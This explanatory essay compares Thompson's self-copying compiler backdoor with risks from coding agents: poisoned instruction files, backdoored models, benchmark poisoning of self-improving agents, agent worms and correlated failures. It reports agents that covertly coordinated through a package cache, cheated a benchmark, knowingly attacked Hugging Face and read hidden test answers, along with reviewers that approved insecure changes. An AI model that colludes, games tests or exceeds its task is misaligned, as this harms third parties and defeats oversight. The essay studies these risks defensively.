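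XcodeGhost, which became public in 2015, was a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone and Mac apps. It secretly added malicious code to the apps developers built with it, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2, and Apple's store accepted those apps. According to Wheeler, the security company FireEye estimated that it had affected more than 4,000 apps. XcodeGhost reached developers when they installed the counterfeit program, and it did not copy itself as Thompson's compiler did.

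### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Wheeler replies that everyone has to trust other people's work, and that programmers lacked a practical way to check it. His method, diverse double-compiling, tests whether a compiler's executable corresponds to its source. It develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

The test needs the suspect executable, its source, and the source of its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced it. The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. The test also needs a compiler of different origin, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler. It then has three steps:

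1. Use the trusted compiler to compile the parent's source. The result is the stage-one compiler.
2. Use the stage-one compiler to compile the suspect's source. The result is the stage-two compiler.
3. Compare the stage-two compiler with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

The stage-one compiler and the real parent are different files because different compilers produced them, but they should behave the same way because they come from the same source. If both compile the suspect's source, their outputs should be identical. A backdoor that exists only in the suspect's executable would make the outputs differ, because the trusted compiler has no instructions to insert it.

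Applied to Thompson's compiler, whose parent had the same source, the test should produce a clean stage-two file of 10,724 bytes. The suspect binary is 12,918 bytes, so the two would not match.

The result holds only if the trusted compiler, and the computers and tools used for the test, contain no backdoor that affects the test. The trusted compiler must also handle the language as the parent's source requires, but it can be slow and lack features that other programs need.

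Finally, the parent must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Small details can make the output differ. Two of Cox's altered compilers, for example, differed at first only because each contained the name of its source file. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the supplier's own build before the test to check that it gives the same executable.

A match in diverse double-compiling shows only that the source describes the executable, so someone still has to read the source. In 2016, for example, programmers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that the technique would not typically detect such additions.

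Wheeler proved the method formally and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. The test caught the backdoor. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building other software, later obtained identical files on three versions of Linux. Wheeler welcomes this result but says it adds only limited confidence, because all three tests used versions of GCC. An attacker who had corrupted GCC early enough might have affected them all.

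### Comparing the compiler with coding agents

Coding agents resemble compilers in that people trust them to produce software, including their own successors. Roesner and Kohno (2026) note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Claude Code writes much of each new version of Claude Code, although people review the changes. How close the resemblance is depends on whether the influence on the code comes from a file in the repository or from the model itself.

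| | Thompson's backdoor | A bad line in AGENTS.md | A flaw the model learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cause is | Compiler's executable | A text file | Model's parameters |
| Can a reviewer read it? | Only in machine instructions | Yes | No |
| How it is copied | Exactly, by a program | Exactly by Git, loosely by agents | Loosely, through training data |
| Does restoring clean source remove it? | No | Yes, for later sessions | No |
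| Can a bit-for-bit test find it? | Yes | The file's own history shows it | No |

Thompson's attack worked because the backdoor was missing from the source code that people reviewed, whereas a malicious instruction is in the instruction file itself. Even the invisible characters in the Rules File Backdoor become readable once a program displays them. If a maintainer deletes a bad line and its copies, the next session starts without it, but Thompson's compiler still contained the backdoor after it was recompiled from clean source.

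A flaw that a model learned in training resembles Thompson's compiler more closely. If a model tends to leave out a bounds check, a maintainer can repair every function in the project and the model may leave out the check again next week. Git history then contains the flawed function, but nothing in the repository explains why the model wrote it that way. The resemblance is incomplete because an agent writes source code, so a reviewer can see that the check is missing without knowing why. Users of Thompson's login program would have had to read machine instructions to see the backdoor.

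Copying between coding agents is also much less exact than in Thompson's compiler, which inserted the same text each time, apart from the bug that lengthened it. Self-spreading instructions changed as agents passed them on, and later models learn only a tendency from earlier models' code. Inexact copying can stop a flaw from spreading, but it also makes the copies harder to find.

The clearest difference is that diverse double-compiling has no equivalent for agents. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often give different code. A model that always gave the same output would not solve this, because the test depends on source code that determines what the compiled program must do. A request such as "add an export button" leaves many decisions open, so two sound agents can write quite different programs, and a mismatch between them is not suspicious.

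For builds that can't match exactly, Wheeler suggests accepting harmless differences, such as dates and extra files that don't affect how the program runs. This doesn't help with agents, because their outputs differ in logic. Running the two programs and comparing their results is more useful, but code that lacks a bounds check still passes ordinary tests.

### Checking one model against others

In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) compares the compiler with a language model that an attacker has altered. McDanel argues that the model is harder to inspect, because an expert can trace the fixed logic of machine instructions, while a model's behaviour comes from a vast number of parameters acting together. For example, an altered model could write exploitable code only when the input contains a particular copyright notice, and developers might dismiss the result as an ordinary mistake.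 This resembles the login half of Thompson's attack, but McDanel doesn't describe a model that inserts the same behaviour into its successors.

McDanel proposes giving the same request to several independently trained models and using the other models to score each model's program. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Each of the other models calculates the average logarithm of these probabilities over the program's tokens. The program's score is the average of their results with the sign reversed, so the program whose tokens are most predictable to the other models gets the lowest score.

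McDanel assumes that the models are diverse enough not to share the same hidden vulnerability, and that the malicious part is a fairly large share of the program. An example with invented numbers shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose the other models give a 200-token program an average log probability of −0.5 per token, for a score of 0.50. If an attacker replaces four tokens with unlikely ones that each have a log probability of −8, the score rises only to 0.65. An honest program in an unusual style could easily score higher. If the flaw is a missing check, the program may contain no unlikely tokens.

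The assumption of diversity is also doubtful for ordinary flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently from the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs, and Wheeler faced a similar objection because of this. He answers that nobody would put the same self-copying backdoor into two unrelated compilers by accident. That is a good defence of diverse double-compiling, but it doesn't cover mistakes such as a missing bounds check, which different programmers and models do make independently.

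McDanel reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often the scoring would catch a planted flaw or reject good code. The scoring might still work against a crude attack on one model, but there is little reason to trust it when several models have learned the same bad habit.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Roesner and Kohno tested systems that come closer to Thompson's compiler. Each system runs a coding agent on a benchmark (a set of test tasks), uses the results to change the agent's prompt or tools, and repeats the process with the new version. The underlying model stays the same. The researchers asked whether an attacker who controlled only the benchmark could make later versions write insecure code on other tasks.

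Their benchmark asked for functions that fetch a web page over a secure connection. Such code normally checks the site's certificate so that an attacker on the network can't impersonate the site. In the poisoned version, every test server had a certificate that fails this check, as internal test servers sometimes do. An agent could pass only by turning the check off, though the tasks didn't mention this.

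The researchers then ran the resulting agents three times on each of ten neutral tasks in which the check would have succeeded. To see whether the flaw persisted, they continued the self-improvement process from one poisoned agent in each system, using three other benchmarks. The table shows the share of solutions that turned off the check.

| System and model | After poisoning | Then a clean version of the benchmark | Then a general security benchmark | Then a benchmark aimed at this flaw |
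|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Agents that had used only the clean benchmark never turned the check off. The general security benchmark probably failed to help because its added certificate task didn't mention a secure web address and so often didn't trigger the bad habit. Only the benchmark the researchers designed with knowledge of the flaw had much effect, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely.

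The attack was less dependable than Thompson's. The Darwin Gödel Machine normally discourages changes that suit only one benchmark, and the researchers had to alter its prompt before the attack worked. Even after that change, Sonnet 4.5 wrote safe code in that system, but not in the other two. Several other vulnerabilities, including a planted backdoor, spread poorly or not at all.

Automatic review gave little protection. SICA sends each proposed change to three model reviewers, and in the Qwen3.5 runs all three endorsed turning off the check everywhere. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the instruction stayed in. When the researchers added a security reviewer, it approved the first harmful change, reasoning that strict checking would cause test failures, and objected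 to the next one.

Git history also became a channel in early tests of Hyperagents, when Sonnet 4.5 searched the history of the task files and found the hidden tests and model answers. Reading the insecure answers made it more susceptible, so the researchers removed the history before the main experiments.

Roesner and Kohno present the persistence as a counterpart to Thompson's attack, but it works differently. Thompson's compiler reinserted the backdoor when someone compiled clean source. The agents kept a harmful instruction or tool because each version was an edited copy of the last and nothing rewarded removing it. Restoring the original agent would therefore remove the flaw, and the researchers found that the original agents wrote safe code. The instruction is also readable, and Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary security tools to find it easily. The persistence is more like that of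 old lines in instruction files that survive because nobody deletes them.

For the same reason, something similar could happen in an ordinary project without an attacker. An agent whose tests run against an internal server might add a line to AGENTS.md about turning off certificate checks, and later agents might follow it when they write code that contacts public sites. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because every task in the poisoned benchmark pushed the agent towards the same flaw. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks among many ordinary ones would have the same effect.

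## Whether spread through codebases could cause correlated catastrophe

Most of the harm described so far stayed within one project, one computer or one experiment. In a correlated catastrophe, many agents would do serious harm in the same way, faster than people could notice and undo it. They might delete data in thousands of projects on the same day, or write the same security flaw into many products that an attacker then breaks into all at once.

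Failures that happen together are worse than the same number of separate ones. Suppose that 10,000 projects each have a 1% chance of losing data each month. If the failures are independent, about 100 projects lose data each month, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. Developers can help each other recover, and toolmakers can learn from the early cases. If all the failures have one cause, no project loses data in most months, but about once in 100 months all 10,000 do. The average loss is the same, but everyone needs help at once.

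### The nine cases compared

The table compares the nine types of cases from earlier sections. The last column shows how far anyone saw the influence spread, not how far it could spread.

| Case | What carries the influence | Does the reader pass it on? | Does harm need an attacker? | How far it travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Text the harness loads | Sometimes, by adding or copying lines | No | 32 projects shared one set of guidelines, source unknown |
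| Copied vulnerabilities | Existing code | Yes, its new code becomes an example | Only to exploit the flaw | One step, from old code to new |
| Hidden instructions in rules files | Text, sometimes invisible | Rarely, since people copy the files | Yes | Every later session on a test computer |
| Instructions left by earlier agents | A saved guess or a README | It can, by repeating the claim | No | One step, in attacks on test machines |
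| Issues, pull requests and review comments | Posts on a hosting site | Sometimes | No | Six later contest entries cited one agent's idea |
| Worms | Malware with stolen credentials | Yes, automatically | Yes | Hundreds of packages and repositories |
| Ideas passed through shared files | Messages, then the agent's own files | Yes, if the text asks for it | Researchers planted them | 20 hops in a simulated chain |
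| Public code as training data | A model's parameters | Only through the code it writes | Only to exploit the flaw | Nobody has measured a chain |
| Thompson's compiler | The compiler's executable | Yes, almost exactly | Yes | One other group at Bell Labs |

Only the worms spread across large numbers of unrelated projects, and a program did the copying. The long chains in which one model persuaded another occurred in experiments, with prompts that researchers had selected because they spread well. Where nobody planted anything, the influence usually travelled one step. So far, no case has started by accident, been copied by agents and spread far.

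### What would have to happen

An instruction in a repository could cause a catastrophe of this kind only if it reached many agents, which is the easiest condition to meet. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day at work and Claude Code was the most widely adopted. Several products now read the same instruction files. Popular packages can carry malware even further. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads, though most of those downloads were not infected.

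The agents would then have to obey the instruction. In the tests of poisoned rules files, they often did, at rates that depended on the model and the harness. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that agents may also continue harmful work that they would not have started. The researchers gave four model setups 20 tasks each. On normal tasks, the agents did something prohibited in 0 to 5% of cases. When the researchers inserted a record of another model's harmful work and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to between 40 and 95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same harmful action directly. The record ended just as the other model was about to take the harmful action, so it prompted the agent much more strongly than a comment in a file would.

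An agent that obeyed would also have to write the instruction where agents on other projects would read it, and this is the step most likely to fail. Agents routinely save text in their own projects, but an ordinary coding task gives them no reason to edit a stranger's repository, and they usually lack permission to do so. In the mind virus experiments, agents with coding tasks often forgot to pass the instructions on. Nobody has documented a text that moved through a series of unrelated repositories because agents chose to copy it.

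The instruction would have to stay harmful as it spread. Retelling usually softened the mind viruses, so text that survives many retellings may be less harmful than the original, unless the original tells agents to copy it word for word.

A correlated catastrophe would require the agents to act at about the same time. An instruction in AGENTS.md takes effect when someone starts a session, so the damage would normally appear over days or weeks, and the first victims could warn the others. A program can act much sooner. ITPro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* describes an npm worm of November 2025 that spread without needing any agent's cooperation. It tried to delete every file the user could change in their home directory if it failed to log in or establish itself. The count of affected repositories had passed 19,000 and was growing by about 1,000 every 30 minutes, though it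 may include repositories that the attackers created to hold stolen data.

Finally, people would have to miss the problem or be unable to reverse it. Reviewers have caught some of the attacks described in earlier sections and missed others, and reversing the damage is harder than deleting the text.

### When spread keeps going

An outbreak keeps growing only if each affected repository leads to more than one other. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. For text or malware in repositories, we can write it as

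*R* = *n* × *a* × *w*

where *n* is the number of new repositories or agents reached before someone removes the text or program, *a* is the chance that one of them adopts it, and *w* is the chance that an adopter passes it on. If *R* stays below 1, every chain eventually dies out, and one starting case leads to 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) cases on average, including itself.

The numbers in this table are assumed, and serve only to show how the condition works.

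| Assumed number | Text that asks agents to repeat it | Program that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| New repositories reached per day | 1 | 3 |
| Days before removal | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of adoption | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of passing it on | 10% | 80% |
| *R* | 0.4 | 3.0 |

With these numbers, an attacker who planted the text in 100 repositories would end up with about 167 affected repositories in total. A single infection by the program would lead to 243 new infections at the fifth hop. If people removed the program after one day instead of five, its *R* would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would die out, even if the program still worked.

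Papadopoulos and colleagues put the condition more simply. A mind virus that infects a new agent with probability *p* tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1 ÷ *p* others. Agents with the text in SOUL.md infected the next agent 55% of the time, so two contacts each would be enough. Agents that had saved the text in another file infected the next agent 17% of the time and would need about six contacts.

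Two groups have estimated *R* for attacks on assistants, with very different results. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who exchanged documents and asked their own assistants to read and write them. The assistants could not contact each other. A poisoned document contained instructions to remember a goal and to send everything the assistant later wrote to an outside service, where the attacker's software added a fresh copy of the instructions. In groups of 30 assistants, those infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. *R* fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained.

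The attack spread more easily in this simulation than it would between repositories, because users kept asking their assistants to write documents for other people and the outside service repaired text that would otherwise have degraded. Even so, more than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that spread the attack most caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. If repositories behave similarly, a few widely copied templates or rules files matter much more than the average project, both to an attacker and to anyone deciding what to scan first.

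In *AgentWorm*, Zhang and colleagues estimate an *R* of 21 to 32, assuming that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. They calculate *R* as ln(1 + 5*s*) ÷ −ln(1 − 0.05), where *s* is the attack's success rate. For *s* = 40%, this gives 1.10 ÷ 0.051, or about 21. If each agent contacted only one other per cycle and people cleaned up half of the infected agents, the same attack would have an *R* of about 0.5. The estimate depends mostly on how often agents contact each other and how quickly people clean up infections, which the researchers did not measure.

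Zhang and colleagues also state that any *R* above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. That is too strong because *R* is an average, and an outbreak still ends if the first infected agent infects no others.

Spread could start by accident, without an attacker. Wu and colleagues point out that a rare event becomes likely when a large population has many chances to produce it. If one session in a million left a dangerous instruction behind, ten million independent sessions would almost certainly produce at least one. But most accidental instructions, such as a mistaken line about skipping tests, contain no request to copy them, so they would probably have a low *R*.

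### A slow build-up of shared flaws

A catastrophe could also build up even if no instruction spreads. Agents could add the same kind of weakness to many projects over months or years by copying existing code or repeating a habit from training. An attacker who learned to exploit it could then attack all of these projects at once, even if the agents never coordinated.

This route does not require a reproduction number above 1, because the number of flawed projects can grow without copying between them. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that agents introduce a flaw into 50 new projects a week and that developers repair 2% of the flawed projects each week. The number of flawed projects rises towards 2,500, where repairs balance additions, and gets halfway there in about 34 weeks. If better scanning doubled the repair rate, the total would level off at 1,250. Copying between projects would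 raise these totals.

The first step of the slow route has stronger evidence than the fast route, since current agents copy flaws without being asked to. But nobody has measured how these flaws build up across many projects. Agents also adapt copied code to each project, so one method of attack might not work on every copy. A flaw in a widely used library is a more direct danger, since every product that includes the library has exactly the same code.

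### The same mistake without any contact

Copies of one model can also fail together without reading anything the others wrote. Because they have the same parameters, the same request may lead them to the same error in projects that have never shared a file. In the Anthropic test described earlier, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a Git branch. A security mistake could recur in the same way, and it would look as if it had spread between projects.

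Sun and colleagues used a paired design that can separate the two explanations. In their C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 9% to 58% when only the surrounding code changed, so that code must have caused the increase. The model still failed 9% of the time with secure examples nearby, and it would probably fail more often with no examples, because the secure code also helped it.

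Researchers can test a suspected channel in the same way, by cutting it. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate environments of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, and found that one could read messages from the other over a default network connection. When they switched off the receiver's network, the messages stopped arriving. If agents in the two environments had made the same mistake, rerunning them without the connection would have shown whether the shared mistake depended on it.

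The two explanations have different remedies. Removing a bad line or closing a channel does not fix an error that every copy of the model makes independently. Using models from several companies may help with that error, but it protects less against copying, since agents from three companies all copied flaws in the C and C++ tasks.

### A message board with 1,200 agents

The clearest evidence that many agents can act together comes from an incident that did not involve spread through code. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate, isolated environments on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them communicated through the internal package store from which they all installed software. Some noticed traces of the others there, and the agents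 turned the store's cache into a message board by creating folders whose names contained messages.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, so they had a common reason to look for a way to cheat. According to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, they had a universal cheat within four hours. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would inspect how they had obtained their answers, so they began a larger search for ways to fool it. This led them to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in the hope of finding details of the scoring program there.

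On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data, and another posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to use it. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 joined in all. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help their "peers".

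The incident is evidence for two of the harder conditions, that agents obey and that they act at the same time. It also shows that an accidental channel can form inside ordinary development infrastructure. But these agents had much more in common than developers' agents usually do. They worked on the same benchmark for one company, often with the same obstacle, and any agent on the board could reach all the others directly, so the attack didn't have to spread from repository to repository. Its pace also depended on a few coordinating agents, and activity dropped sharply when a large group of runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

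### Two forecasts

In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, written on 5 March 2026, soon after the Cline incident, the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) predicted a worm that would start in an open-source project with automated review or code generation and use credentials stored on developers' machines to reach other projects. Because a language model would make its decisions, the worm would change its technique from one attack to the next and be harder to detect. She saw a first hint of this in the Cline attack, which had installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 computers, apparently without giving the agent anything to do.

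Within months, several worms spread through open-source projects using stolen credentials. This supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the original Shai-Hulud worm had done the same in September 2025. None of the reports described here includes a worm whose behaviour a model decides as it goes, which was the newer part of the prediction.

Lemmer-Webber expected such a worm to reach systems whose owners had never chosen to use AI agents, and on this point the later worms fit her forecast well. This also means that her advice to open-source developers, to avoid agents for writing and reviewing code, offers only limited protection, since a developer who followed it could still have installed an infected package. Making automated agents read-only, as Cline plans to do, removes much of the same danger while giving up less.

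Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses "a real but currently limited risk". Besides attackers' lack of incentive, they note that each virus took considerable effort to develop and often failed on other models, and that companies' work against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) should also protect against harmful mind viruses. *Share-Borne AI Virus* supports the point about effort but is less reassuring about the future. Its researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a prompt that spread among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, but in the larger simulations that prompt reached 60 to 80% of the assistants. They stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the expense, so their results don't show that it is immune.

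These two forecasts are compatible because Lemmer-Webber expected a worm that steals credentials, while "limited" refers to ideas that spread by persuasion. Papadopoulos and colleagues also warn that once many agents are infected, people might have to reset most of them at the same time, or those still infected would reinfect the others.

### Review, diversity and version control

Sceptics can reasonably argue that software development already has protections against this kind of spread. People review changes, projects use different tools and models, and Git keeps every old version.

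Review sometimes works, and in the AISI incident one careful reader was enough to stop the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the member of the public who exposed the malicious pull request as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student. But Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts, both run by the agent, argued against him. He confirmed it by running the code in isolation with Claude's help, which few reviewers would do for every change.

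Attackers can also avoid review. In the November 2026 campaign that used 4,837 stolen accounts, they opened harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories to find out where they could write, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). They then pushed their code without waiting for approval, and it ran in more than 1,800 repositories. About 92% of the pull requests were still open when the article appeared, but the campaign was only two days old, so that figure is weak evidence of how carefully maintainers review.

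Model diversity is more useful than the simulations suggest. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, every assistant in a group ran the same model, and the researchers had developed the attack for that model. A mixture of models would probably have slowed the attack, since some models reject instructions that others accept. A mixture would not have slowed a worm whose commands run in the harness, and it does little if most developers use the same few products.

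Version control is probably the strongest of the three protections. A maintainer can remove a bad instruction and restore the old code in minutes, and a hosting site can act on many projects at once. According to the German article *Miasma-Wurm*, GitHub automatically disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds, though that doesn't include the time needed to find the problem. Disabling a repository also doesn't affect copies on developers' computers.

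Git can restore the files it stores, but it can't bring back a customer database that an agent deleted or make a stolen key secret again. In the November campaign, the attackers reversed their own changes within a minute and deleted the logs, so a restored repository could look as if nothing had happened. They had also created new ways into victims' cloud accounts. Help Net Security warns that some of these keep working after the owner has replaced every password and key. Someone has to find and remove each one by hand.
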